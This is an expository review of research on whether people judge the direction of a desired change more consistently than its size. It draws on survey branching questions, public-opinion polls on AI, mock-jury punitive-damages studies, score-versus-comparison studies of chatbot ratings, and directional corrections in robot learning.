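If people's answers about size were mostly noise, researchers could drop the question about size and lose nothing. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009) tested something close to this in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*. They started with a three-option direction question, added the follow-up answers in stages, and checked whether each addition made the answers better at predicting related opinions. For example, they used people's approval of George W. Bush to predict how much they wanted military spending to change.

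In an internet survey, 881 people chose a direction, and then half picked from two levels of intensity and half from three. Approval of Bush predicted the desired change in military spending 9.5% more strongly with two levels than with direction alone, and 18.1% more strongly with three. The researchers found the same order in a telephone survey and across several other opinions.

Asking people who had chosen the middle option whether they leaned one way didn't help, and in the telephone survey it made predictions worse. In both surveys the middle option was exact, such as keeping spending "the same". Malhotra and colleagues therefore recommend a seven-point scale, made up of a direction question followed by three levels of intensity, with no follow-up for people who want no change. They measured validity and did not ask anyone the same question twice, so people could still be more consistent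 about a direction than about a size. But people evidently know something about how strongly they feel, and a question that asks only for direction doesn't record it.

In *Who cares*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked Americans about ten policies and then gave them chances to act, for example by donating to a gun control group or writing to a senator. A two-step question about direction and strength did reasonably well at identifying the people who would act on their opinions, and it did better when the researchers also asked how important each issue was to the person.

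Earlier studies of reliability don't favour very short scales either. Krosnick and Berent cite seven that they say indicate seven-point scales are more reliable than scales with more or fewer points. They use this to explain why, awkwardly for their theory, people in the 1950s were less consistent about policy than about party even though the National Election Studies asked about both with branching questions. The policy questions had only five points. They also asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people agree whatever the statement is.

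### Questions that ask only for a direction

Since the 1970s, interviewers for the General Social Survey have asked American adults whether the country is spending too much money, too little, or about the right amount on each of a list of problems, such as crime and health. These questions have the same form as the direction question about the refusal, and respondents never give the size of the change they want.

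In the 1990s the political scientist Christopher Wlezien used answers of this kind to compare the public to a thermostat, which turns the heating up or down depending on whether a room is colder or warmer than its setting. In symbols,

$$R = P^{*} - P$$

where P* is the level of spending that the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R is the change it wants. If the government spends more and P* stays the same, R falls, and fewer people should say "too little". Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and on a group of social programmes. Directions from many people, none of whom named an amount, moved in a sensible way when the budget changed.

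The thermostat model also complicates any test of consistency. Suppose a rater says "less cautious" in March, the developer makes the chatbot less cautious, and the rater says "about right" in June. The answer changed because the chatbot did, and the rater's preferred level of caution may be the same. To measure consistency, researchers have to ask people to judge the same thing both times. They can do this by showing the same chatbot refusal twice, but they can't hold the federal budget fixed between surveys.

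Pollsters now ask similar questions about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) includes one on whether the government has regulated AI too little, too much or about the right amount. AP-NORC asked Americans about the pace of AI development for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

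The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The "too quickly" share was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, but fewer people chose the other two answers. People without a clear view may therefore tend to pick "about right" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure", although the two polls also differed in date and wording.

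YouGov (2026) asked similar questions twice within a month. In the poll of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said so, so the overall figure must have been below 71%. Some of the difference could be due to wording or chance.

The totals in two polls can match even if many people changed their answers. If 64% of people say "too fast" both times, everyone may have given the same answer twice, or 36% of the public may have switched away from "too fast" while another 36% switched to it, so that 72% changed their answers. To tell which happened, pollsters would have to ask the same people again, as Krosnick and Berent did. If individuals waver but their changes cancel out, a developer who needs only the majority's direction may not mind, but one who adjusts a chatbot to each user's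 answers would be acting on noise.

### Blame on a scale and blame in dollars

An experiment on mock jurors is probably the best-known evidence that lay people agree in their judgements until someone asks them for an amount. It concerned punitive damages, which an American court can order a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) is the technical version, and *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) is a longer account for lawyers.

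The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely it should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group said how many dollars the company should pay in punitive damages. The cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and the seriousness of the injury.

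To estimate how predictable a jury would be, the researchers simulated juries from these answers in four steps:

1. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the jury's verdict.
2. They repeated this until they had 60 sets of 28 verdicts for each of the three questions.
3. They calculated the correlation between every pair of sets. A high correlation meant that two independent sets of juries would treat the same cases similarly.
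4. They took the median of these correlations.

The correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. In the case people thought deserved the most punishment, the median award was $2 million, and the middle 95% of the simulated juries' awards ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million. With larger juries of 30 members, the correlation for dollars rose to 0.80.

Sunstein and colleagues think that people agreed about how bad the behaviour was but had no shared way of turning that judgement into money. In magnitude estimation, an experimenter can assign a number to the first tone, but jurors have no agreed starting point like this. One juror may think in tens of thousands of dollars and another in millions, even if both would double the award for a case twice as bad. Ariely and colleagues found a similar pattern with prices, where the starting level was arbitrary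 but the relative amounts made sense. A developer who asked raters how much they would pay for a better answer could expect the same difficulty.

Juries' punishment ratings predicted the public's dollar awards better than juries' dollar awards did. Sunstein and colleagues treated the median award from everyone who judged a case as the community's view. Verdicts on the punishment scale had a correlation of 0.77 with this median, compared with 0.69 for verdicts in dollars. The researchers then used a formula to convert the punishment ratings into dollars. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to the median than the dollar juries did, and in the typical case the dollar juries' error was about twice as large. The researchers suggested that courts could ask jurors how severely to punish and leave the amount to a formula or a judge.

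The researchers compared two ways of asking for a size. One had a fixed top ("How severely should the company be punished, from 0 to 6?") and the other did not. If anything, the high correlations for punishment suggest that groups of lay people can answer a seven-point question about size quite reliably. The experiment is a good reason to avoid open-ended amounts, but it didn't test whether people would do better still with "more" or "less".

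The correlations also describe groups of 12, and individuals agreed much less. If two individuals' ratings have a correlation of r across the cases, the standard formula for the averages of 12 people gives

$$r_{12} = \frac{12r}{1 + 11r}$$

An r of only about 0.4 is enough to make $r_{12}$ 0.89. (The juries' verdicts were medians, but Sunstein and colleagues say using averages made little difference to the ratings.) Agreement was also easier because the cases varied so much. Average punishment ratings ran from about 0.5 to 5.1, nearly the whole scale, whereas a developer may want raters to distinguish between replies that are all moderately cautious. Nobody judged the same case twice, so the experiment measures agreement between people, not whether each person would give the same answer again.

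People agreed more about the order of the cases than about the exact ratings. Women's punishment ratings averaged 0.37 points higher than men's, but the two groups' average ratings for the 28 versions correlated at 0.97. Correlations between groups with different incomes, ages and ethnic backgrounds were 0.96 or higher. Sunstein and colleagues warn that this agreement may not hold for other kinds of case, such as racial discrimination cases.

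The dollar awards also contained information that the ratings did not. People gave large companies about the same outrage and punishment ratings as medium-sized ones, but made them pay nearly twice as much, about $1 million on average compared with $526,000. They seem to have reasoned that a large company needs a larger fine to be punished equally.

### The dispute over real juries

Unlike the people in Texas, real jurors hear lawyers argue and then discuss the case, but discussion doesn't seem to make awards more consistent. Kahneman and colleagues later studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members, and found that deliberation made awards less predictable, because it made large awards much larger and small awards even smaller. In *Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Hastie, Payne and colleagues (2002) describe two real juries that heard identical cases against BMW before the same judge.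 One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing. Feigenson, reviewing the book in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently*, counts some twenty experiments behind its main findings, one of which is that jurors share moral intuitions but award erratic amounts.

Exxon paid for the Texas experiment. In 1994 a jury had ordered the company to pay $5 billion in punitive damages over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it stood to gain from evidence that such awards are arbitrary. Sunstein and colleagues disclose the funding and say that Exxon is not responsible for their analysis or conclusions.

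Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues studied punitive damages awarded by real juries and found that objective features of a case predicted the logarithm of the award rather well. They used this to challenge the idea that punitive damages are unpredictable. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $100,000 to $1 million is the same size as the step from $1 million to $10 million, so a few enormous awards don't dominate the results.

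Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding and see no conflict with their own. They reply that companies and the people who sue them live "in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". Two awards close together on a logarithmic scale can be millions of dollars apart, and a company has to pay the actual sum. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky also drew a different conclusion from Eisenberg's data.

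For understanding what lay people can judge, Eisenberg's result matters more than this reply suggests. If jurors can tell a case that deserves thousands from one that deserves millions, they have a rough sense of size, and some of the disorder in the raw dollar figures comes from the unit. The correlation of 0.42 probably understates how much the Texas jurors knew about amounts, because a few huge awards can strongly affect it.

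Jurors can also give steadier amounts when they have something to compare a case with. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Saks and others on compensation for pain and suffering. Some people learned the average award for the type of injury, others the range that most awards fell into, and others the awards in four similar cases. Awards varied much less in all these groups. Raters asked how much a chatbot should change might benefit from similar help, such as a few replies already placed on the scale.

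## Are people more consistent when they compare AI outputs than when they score them?

Showing raters a second reply also gives them something to compare the first with. In the few studies that tried both formats, people agreed somewhat more when they compared two AI outputs than when they judged each one separately, but in each study, either the advantage or the study itself was small. None of these studies included a direction question.

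### How developers use scores and comparisons

Developers collect ratings and pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies. Many allow ties in the comparisons, and some let people say whether a reply is "slightly" or "much" better.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually use the answers. They train a reward model, a second AI system that learns to predict people's judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get high scores from the reward model. The whole process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

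With comparisons, the reward model usually learns from a formula like this one:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_a - R_b)}}$$

Here $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the rewards for the two replies. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each reply half the time. If one reward is a point higher, it predicts that people will choose that reply 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88% of the time.

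One advantage of comparisons is that they depend only on the difference between the rewards for two replies. A strict rater might score the replies 3 and 4 and a generous rater 6 and 7, but both would choose the same reply. A reward model that learns from the scores has to account for the difference in strictness. Comparisons also suit tasks that are hard to score. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives the example of a Shakespearean poem about roses and a lake. Few people would know what makes such a poem a 5, but most could say which of two they liked better.

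Researchers who evaluate AI writing use both formats. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers on long AI-generated texts from computational linguistics conferences. Pairwise comparisons appeared in 22% of the papers, Likert scales (rating scales with a few ordered points) in 22% and numeric scales in 21%. The most common number of judges was three, and only 46% of the papers reported how well the judges agreed. Mei and colleagues did not test which format was more consistent, and many of the papers don't give enough information to work it out.

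### Why scores and comparisons disagreed 60% of the time

Bansal and colleagues tested whether scoring replies and comparing them lead to the same preferences. They used 500 pairs of replies written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, and recruited 26 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Thirteen workers scored single replies from 1 to 7, while the other thirteen saw pairs and chose the better reply or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three.

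Bansal and colleagues treated the reply with the higher score as the preferred one. Scores of 5 and 4 counted as a preference for the first reply, and two 5s counted as a tie. These inferred preferences differed from the direct choices for about 60% of pairs.

That sounds as if people usually reversed their preference when the format changed, but most of the disagreements involved a tie. Adding up the published percentages gives this breakdown:

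| Result for a pair of replies | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite replies | 14.2% |

The two formats produced opposite preferences for only about one pair in seven. Among pairs without a tie in either format, they disagreed on 34%, whereas guessing would give about 50%. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.11 with ties and 0.32 without them.

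The scores produced more ties than the choices, 40.8% compared with 30.9%. Workers gave about 80% of replies a score above 4, and many replies got the maximum of 7, so good replies often had the same score. Rounding may also have added ties. In a separate check on agreement, Bansal and colleagues averaged three workers' scores and rounded the average to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both have become 5.

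Different workers used the two formats, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one worker's choice matched the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring agreement between the formats the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. By this measure, changing the format made no more difference than changing the person. The comparison isn't exact, because three people's combined answers should be steadier than one person's, and the format may still have had some effect.

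Bansal and colleagues also collected scores from 1 to 7 for two replies shown together. The preferences inferred from these scores disagreed with those inferred from separate scores for 58% of pairs. Both formats used numbers, which suggests that replacing a number with a choice was not the main problem.

### Did people value different things in each format?

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people gave higher scores to denser replies but favoured accuracy when comparing. However, one of their main examples, from workers who were asked to explain their answers, shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, following a long list of rules. Two of the three people who compared the replies preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter reply "kind of boring". The people who scored the replies gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2, mostly because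 it broke the rules, and the shorter one 4, 4 and 5.

People may well attend to different things in the two formats, but a few explanations can't show that they do so systematically. Close calls are a simpler explanation for many of the disagreements. If two replies are about equally good, small accidents of attention can decide which one a person prefers. The replies' scores differed by 1.28 points on average when the two formats gave different winners, compared with 1.58 when they gave the same one.

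In a 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, cited by Ghafouri and colleagues, the format itself reversed people's preferences, so that they chose one option directly but gave the other a higher number. Bansal and colleagues also found that the format affected which AI system looked best. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the results with a reference system's replies, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the replies instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and about 5 for the one trained on scores.

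Disagreement between the two formats doesn't show which is more consistent. Even if everyone would repeat their own judgements exactly, the formats could disagree 60% of the time because people who scored outputs cared most about accuracy and people who compared them cared most about style. They could also disagree that often if one group was guessing. Bansal and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same item twice, and they measured agreement between people differently in each format. A worker's score differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, which can't be compared with 62.7% agreement on choices.

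### The same people in both formats

In the best-matched study, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same machine translations in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity, which the researchers turned into a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they only said whether one of two translations was better or much better than the other, or whether the two were about the same.

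There were 8 translators for Chinese to English and 10 for English to German. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. To compare the formats fairly, Song and colleagues reduced every answer to "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". They calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and works with more than two raters.

| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
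|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing without marking errors raised agreement by only about 0.02 for Chinese and 0.01 for German. The translators agreed more when they saw both translations and still had to judge each in detail. Dropping the detailed judgements cut the cost by about a third but lost most of the gain in agreement for German.

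Seeing the translations side by side seems to have helped because it kept the translators' standards consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. For German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. A rater who scores AI replies one at a time may likewise penalise a fault in one reply and overlook it in the next.

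Song and colleagues note that the separate judgements were made in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so the translators may have changed in between. They say the gains in agreement were not significant for experts, and suggest that crowd workers might benefit more. Agreement was low overall, partly because they deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

A smaller study found a larger advantage for comparisons. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, had eight people score ten captions from 1 to 5 for how well each fitted its image, make ten comparisons between captions of different images, and make ten between two captions of the same image. The researchers turned the scores into implied choices and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.69 for the scores, 0.85 for comparisons across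 different images and 0.78 for comparisons within the same image.

The tasks used different items, and the comparisons between different images were much easier. The captions in those pairs differed by an average of 2.57 points in an earlier set of ratings, compared with 1.16 for captions of the same image. Based on their published ratings, any two of the ten scored captions differed by about 1.4 points on average, which is closer to the same-image gap. The fairest contrast is therefore 0.69 against 0.78, from eight people and ten questions.

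The results were also biased in favour of scoring, because Minni and colleagues left out pairs to which a rater had given the same score. These pairs are often the hardest to tell apart, and people making comparisons had to choose every time. Comparing was only slightly faster, at about 9.5 seconds per answer against 10.2 for scoring, although a related study of paintings found a much larger time saving.

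Shah and colleagues ran crowd experiments that randomly assigned people to score or compare, but these did not involve chatbot replies. No published study seems to have asked the same lay people to both score and compare the same chatbot replies, and then to do both again later.

### Do longer scales make scores less consistent?

If people have trouble with numbers, they should be less consistent when scoring on finer scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* by having 12 graduate students each score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included chatbot answers, summaries and possibly offensive statements.

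Li and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between raters with the differences between items. It is about zero when people answer at random, so it needs no further correction for chance agreement. For the average of all 12 students, the hundred-point scale was about as reliable (0.953) as the five-point scale (0.957), and the middle scale scored 0.941.

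These figures are for group averages, so they overstate how reliable one student's scores would be. The formula for averages of 12 people, used earlier for the mock juries, implies a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one student. On open-ended chatbot answers, the group's reliability on the shortest scale was 0.90, which implies about 0.43 for one student. The difficulty of the question affected reliability more than the length of the scale did.

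Students could also give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The experiment shows that widening the range of numbers did little harm, but it didn't test a coarse scale or a comparison.

### Do people repeat their choices?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) gives the most direct evidence on how consistently people compare chatbot replies. People recruited through Prolific judged pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair used personal information about them and the other didn't. They could say that either reply was much better or slightly better, or that the two were about the same.

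Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The researchers did not correct this figure for chance. In the main data, people called 18% of pairs about the same, so someone who guessed the second time would have picked the same side about 41% of the time. On that assumption, the corrected figure is about 0.46.

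When people had first called a reply "much better", they chose the same side again 74% of the time. For "slightly better" the figure was 59%, only a little higher than guessing would give. With so few pairs the difference could be chance, but it is consistent with people knowing how sure they are.

People can be even less consistent when they have more options. For *InterSocialBench* (2026), participants read short scenes about a companion robot in the home and picked the best action for it, without using numbers. When a scene came up again, they made the same top choice 43 times and a different one 56 times. Each person repeated only one scene, so the researchers can't tell whether people were careless or had no settled preference.

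Scores can also be consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used five-point scales to score how alike pairs of AI replies were in form, in meaning and overall. After a long delay, they scored some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. The average change was between 0.21 and 0.33 points, and no score changed by more than one point. If all the scores were whole numbers, annotators gave the same score 67% to 79% of the time.

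That is at least as good as the 68% for people choosing between personalised and ordinary replies, even though a five-point scale offers more ways to differ. But judging two texts on their form or meaning differs from saying which one you would rather receive. Scores of liking can be far less stable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who scored the same chatbot reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. People's consistency may depend more on what they have to judge than on whether they answer with a number.

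### Nobody asked for more or less

In all these studies, people judged finished outputs. No published study seems to have tested whether lay people give the same answer when asked again if a chatbot should do more or less of something.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes close, because it varied how much personal information the chatbot used. People preferred the personalised reply in 43% of cases when the chatbot had cautious instructions, 39% when it had ordinary instructions and 35% when it was told to personalise whenever possible. A developer could reasonably conclude that the last setting was too strong for many people.

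That is a direction for the group, and the developer has to work it out from many comparisons. It doesn't show what each person wanted, since someone who preferred the impersonal reply might still have liked a slightly personalised one best. The researchers could have found out by adding one question under each personalised reply, asking whether it should have used more, less or the same amount of the chatbot's information about the person.

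### Length, position and other shortcuts

High agreement on comparisons would mean little if everyone chose the longer reply, or the one on the left. Length is a particular worry because people can see at a glance which of two replies is longer, whereas they have to judge the length of a single reply against others they remember.

Position bias is the easier of the two to handle. If the researcher randomises the order of the replies separately for each person, two people who always choose the left-hand reply will agree only half the time, so their shared bias shows up as disagreement.

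People also seem less prone to this bias than some AI judges. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which studied how people read chatbot replies before choosing between them, found no preference for the first or second position. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the combined choices favoured the first reply in 32% of pairs and the second in 37%, a gap that could be chance. They also gave the task to GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the replies in both orders, and counted a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order. With this rule, 47% of pairs ended up as ties.

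Length is harder to rule out, because moving a reply on the screen doesn't change its length. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of a length bias: chosen and rejected replies both averaged 49.5 words, and high-scoring replies were no longer than low-scoring ones. But they had capped the length of every reply, which left less variation for people to react to, and they caution that people may prefer longer replies in other settings.

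People don't agree enough for length to explain their choices. If everyone followed length, agreement would be nearly perfect whenever one reply was clearly longer. Song and colleagues' translators reached an alpha of only 0.24 when choosing. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, people who went back and forth between the two replies disagreed more often, which suggests that they found the choice hard and weren't applying a simple rule.

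A weaker shared habit could still account for some of the agreement, especially when researchers combine many people's answers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies. When the researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves, the preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. They randomised the order of the replies, so position can't explain this. But if many people slightly preferred shorter advertisements, that preference would appear in both halves and make the result look more reliable.

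Counting or excluding ties can also make comparisons look more or less consistent than they are. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed on about 63% of chatbot comparisons when ties were counted and about 81% when they were excluded. Corrected for chance agreement, assuming all options are equally likely, these figures become about 0.45 and 0.62. Excluding ties removes many close comparisons, and the remaining pairs are more likely to differ in something obvious, such as length.

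Raters can take the same shortcuts when scoring, for example by giving every long reply a 6. Researchers could test for such shortcuts in either format with the kind of edits already described for checking AI judges. Padding a reply with sentences that add nothing should barely affect people's answers, while introducing a factual error without changing the length should affect them.

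## What happens when people correct a machine by direction alone?

People who teach robots often tell them to go left or right, or to do more or less of something. In the study closest to the missing experiment on chatbots, *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020), volunteers corrected simulated robots that learned either from the direction of each correction alone or from both its direction and size. The study reports that volunteers needed at most about a third as many corrections when the robots learned from direction alone. It is much less clear that they needed fewer because people judge direction better than size.

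### What makes a correction valid

Jin and colleagues assume that the person teaching the robot wants to keep a cost J low, where J is a number that is lowest when the robot moves exactly as the person wants. The person can't write down a formula for J but can see when a movement is wrong. A correction, a, is a change to u, the robot's current commands to its motors.

A magnitude correction is valid if the robot would do better after making the whole change:

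$$J(u + a) < J(u)$$

A directional correction is valid if it points downhill, whatever its length, so that a small enough step that way would lower the cost:

$$\langle -\nabla J(u),\, a \rangle > 0$$

Here −∇J(u) is the direction in which the cost falls fastest, and the formula requires the correction to be less than 90 degrees from it.

Suppose there is only one command, u, to set, and J(u) = (u − 10)², so the person's preferred level is 10. At u = 4, J is 36, and any increase of less than 12 lowers it (at u = 16, J is 36 again). At u = 9, only an increase of less than 2 helps. "Up" is right in both cases, but "up by 3" would improve the robot's behaviour at u = 4 and worsen it at u = 9.

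Even when there are many commands to set, half of all possible directions remain valid however close the robot gets, while the range of valid magnitude corrections keeps shrinking.

This doesn't show that people judge direction better when nobody asks them for a size. For a bowl-shaped cost function like the one in the example, every valid magnitude correction also points in a valid direction. People's directions must therefore be valid at least as often as their magnitude corrections, just as collapsing a seven-point scale into three categories cannot lower raw agreement. Jin and colleagues assume that people keep giving correct directions as the robot improves, although direction may become harder to judge near the preferred level.

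### How directions narrow down what someone wants

Jin and colleagues' robots learn by a cutting-plane method, in which each correction cuts away part of the space of possible goals. Suppose the preferred level could be anywhere from 0 to 16. The robot tries 8, and the person says "up", which rules out everything below 8. The robot then tries 12, and the person says "down", then 10, and the person says "up". These three corrections place the level between 10 and 12 without the person naming an amount.

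The robots in the study had more to learn. J was a weighted sum of several features, such as the robot's position and the effort of its motors, and the robot had to find the weights. A simulated arm had five weights and a simulated drone had seven. Each possible goal is then a point in a space with five or seven dimensions, and learning repeats four steps:

1. The robot takes the weights at the centre of the remaining space (the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it).
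2. It plans and carries out the movement with the lowest cost under those weights.
3. The person watches and corrects the movement.
4. The method discards every set of weights under which the correction would have pointed uphill.

With two weights, the fourth step draws a line through the current guess and discards everything on one side. Because the guess is at the centre, each correction removes at least a fifth of the remaining space for the arm and at least a seventh for the drone.

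The method never restores what it has discarded, so a wrong direction can permanently rule out the level a person wants. If a person whose preferred level is 11 says "down" at 8 by mistake, the robot will never go above 8 again. To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues let the robot average several corrections before each cut, so only the average direction has to be right.

### Seventeen volunteers and two games

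The volunteers were 17 people from Purdue University's College of Engineering. Five had no background in robotics or a related field, and all were new to the games. In one game, a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a drone had to fly through a gate and land. The volunteers watched each movement and pressed keys to correct it, for example to push the drone up or down. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate, so they could learn about them only from the corrections.

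For comparison, Jin and colleagues used an existing method that learns from magnitude corrections. Every volunteer played five rounds of each game with each method. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the methods across volunteers and didn't tell them which one was running. A round counted as a failure if the robot hadn't succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the drone game.

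| | Direction only | Direction and size | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, arm | 97.65% | 80.00% | 2.25 | 0.031 |
| Success rate, drone | 94% | 82% | 2.24 | 0.032 |
| Corrections per success, arm | 3.66 | 11.21 | 7.27 | below 0.001 |
| Corrections per success, drone | 3.27 | 12.20 | 13.32 | below 0.001 |
| Early failed rounds per person, arm | 0 | 0.82 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Early failed rounds per person, drone | 0 | 0.24 | 1.73 | 0.09 |

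The t-score compares the difference between the methods with the variation between people, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods worked equally well. Early failed rounds are the rounds a person lost before starting to win consistently. In a survey afterwards, 10 of the 17 people said the robot seemed much "smarter" when it learned from direction alone.

In the arm game, lack of practice explains most of the failures with sizes. The success rates correspond to 2 failures in 85 rounds with direction alone and 17 with direction and size, and about 14 of those 17 were early. Practice explains less of the difference in the drone game, where only about 4 of the 15 failures with sizes were early.

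The evidence for a higher success rate is weaker than the evidence for fewer corrections. The p-values match a test that assumes different people used each method, but the same 17 people used both. For the drone game, the published averages and standard deviations also imply a t-score of about 2.0, which is borderline statistically significant, rather than the reported 2.24. The limit on corrections also worked against the slower method, because volunteers who used sizes needed about 12 corrections to succeed with the drone and were allowed only 15.

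### Better judgement or a better learner?

Jin and colleagues think that volunteers often overcorrected when the size of a correction counted. That is plausible, but the two methods also learned differently. The magnitude method estimates the movement that the person intended and shifts the weights a little according to how that movement differs from the robot's own, rather than ruling out possible goals.

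The cutting-plane method also learned from fewer corrections than the magnitude method when no people took part. Jin and colleagues tested both on a simulated pendulum, using a program that always gave the right direction. The magnitude method learned slowly when the corrections were small, and with the largest ones its errors rose sharply after about 30 corrections. In a similar test in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a cutting-plane method needed about 12 simulated corrections, while a method that used both direction and size needed about 240. A large gap in the number of corrections can therefore arise without human error.

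The way volunteers expressed size may also have caused some of the trouble. They used the same keys with both methods, and the magnitude method treated a longer press as a larger correction. Since they didn't know which method was running, they may not have known when the length of a press mattered. A person can also know roughly how much higher a drone should fly without knowing how long to hold a key. Similarly, mock jurors agreed on how severely to punish a company but not on how many dollars it should pay.

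Jin and colleagues did not measure whether people repeated their judgements. Their recordings might show how often volunteers gave the same first correction, because each round with the cutting-plane method seems to have started from the same weights and therefore the same movement.

The results may also not apply to lay people who judge chatbots. All the volunteers came from an engineering college, and everyone could see whether the drone had hit the gate, whereas people who rate a chatbot's refusal have no similarly visible way to tell whether it was right.

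Jin and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the objective function has several local optima, which are solutions better than anything close to them. The method works only if all the corrections aim at the same solution. For example, a drone might be able to pass a pillar safely on either side. If a person says "left" on one flight and "right" on the next, each correction may be sensible for one of the routes, but together they can make the learning fail. Similarly, a rater might accept either a one-line referral to a pharmacist or a full explanation of the risks of ibuprofen, but dislike anything in between. That rater could reasonably ask for a medium-length reply to be shorter one day and longer the next.

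### What later robot studies changed

Xie and colleagues used directions to teach robots safety limits instead of goals. Fifteen students played two games, again with a drone and an arm, and succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both, with about 16 corrections per success. With a real arm that had to pour water while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials. No volunteers gave sizes for comparison. The main cause of failure was wrong directions from the volunteers. In one failed trial, a volunteer mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not get the drone back on course.

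The same research group later made cutting less sensitive to people's mistakes. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) group people's answers into batches, use a voting rule to decide each cut, and cut more conservatively. Their method did much better than an existing one when many answers were wrong, although it learns from choices between pairs of movements rather than directions.

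*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) kept the learning method the same and changed only the feedback, which gives a clearer idea of how much knowing the size helps. The teacher was a program that made no mistakes. Averaged over four simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 95.4% of the time when the teacher gave the exact action and 93.3% when it gave only a direction, though learning from directions took about 40% longer. The robot treated each direction as pointing to a region of better actions. An older method, which treats a direction as an exact target a short distance away, succeeded only 39.3% of the time. Because the teacher was error-free, these tests show how little a robot may lose without sizes, but not whether people give directions more reliably.

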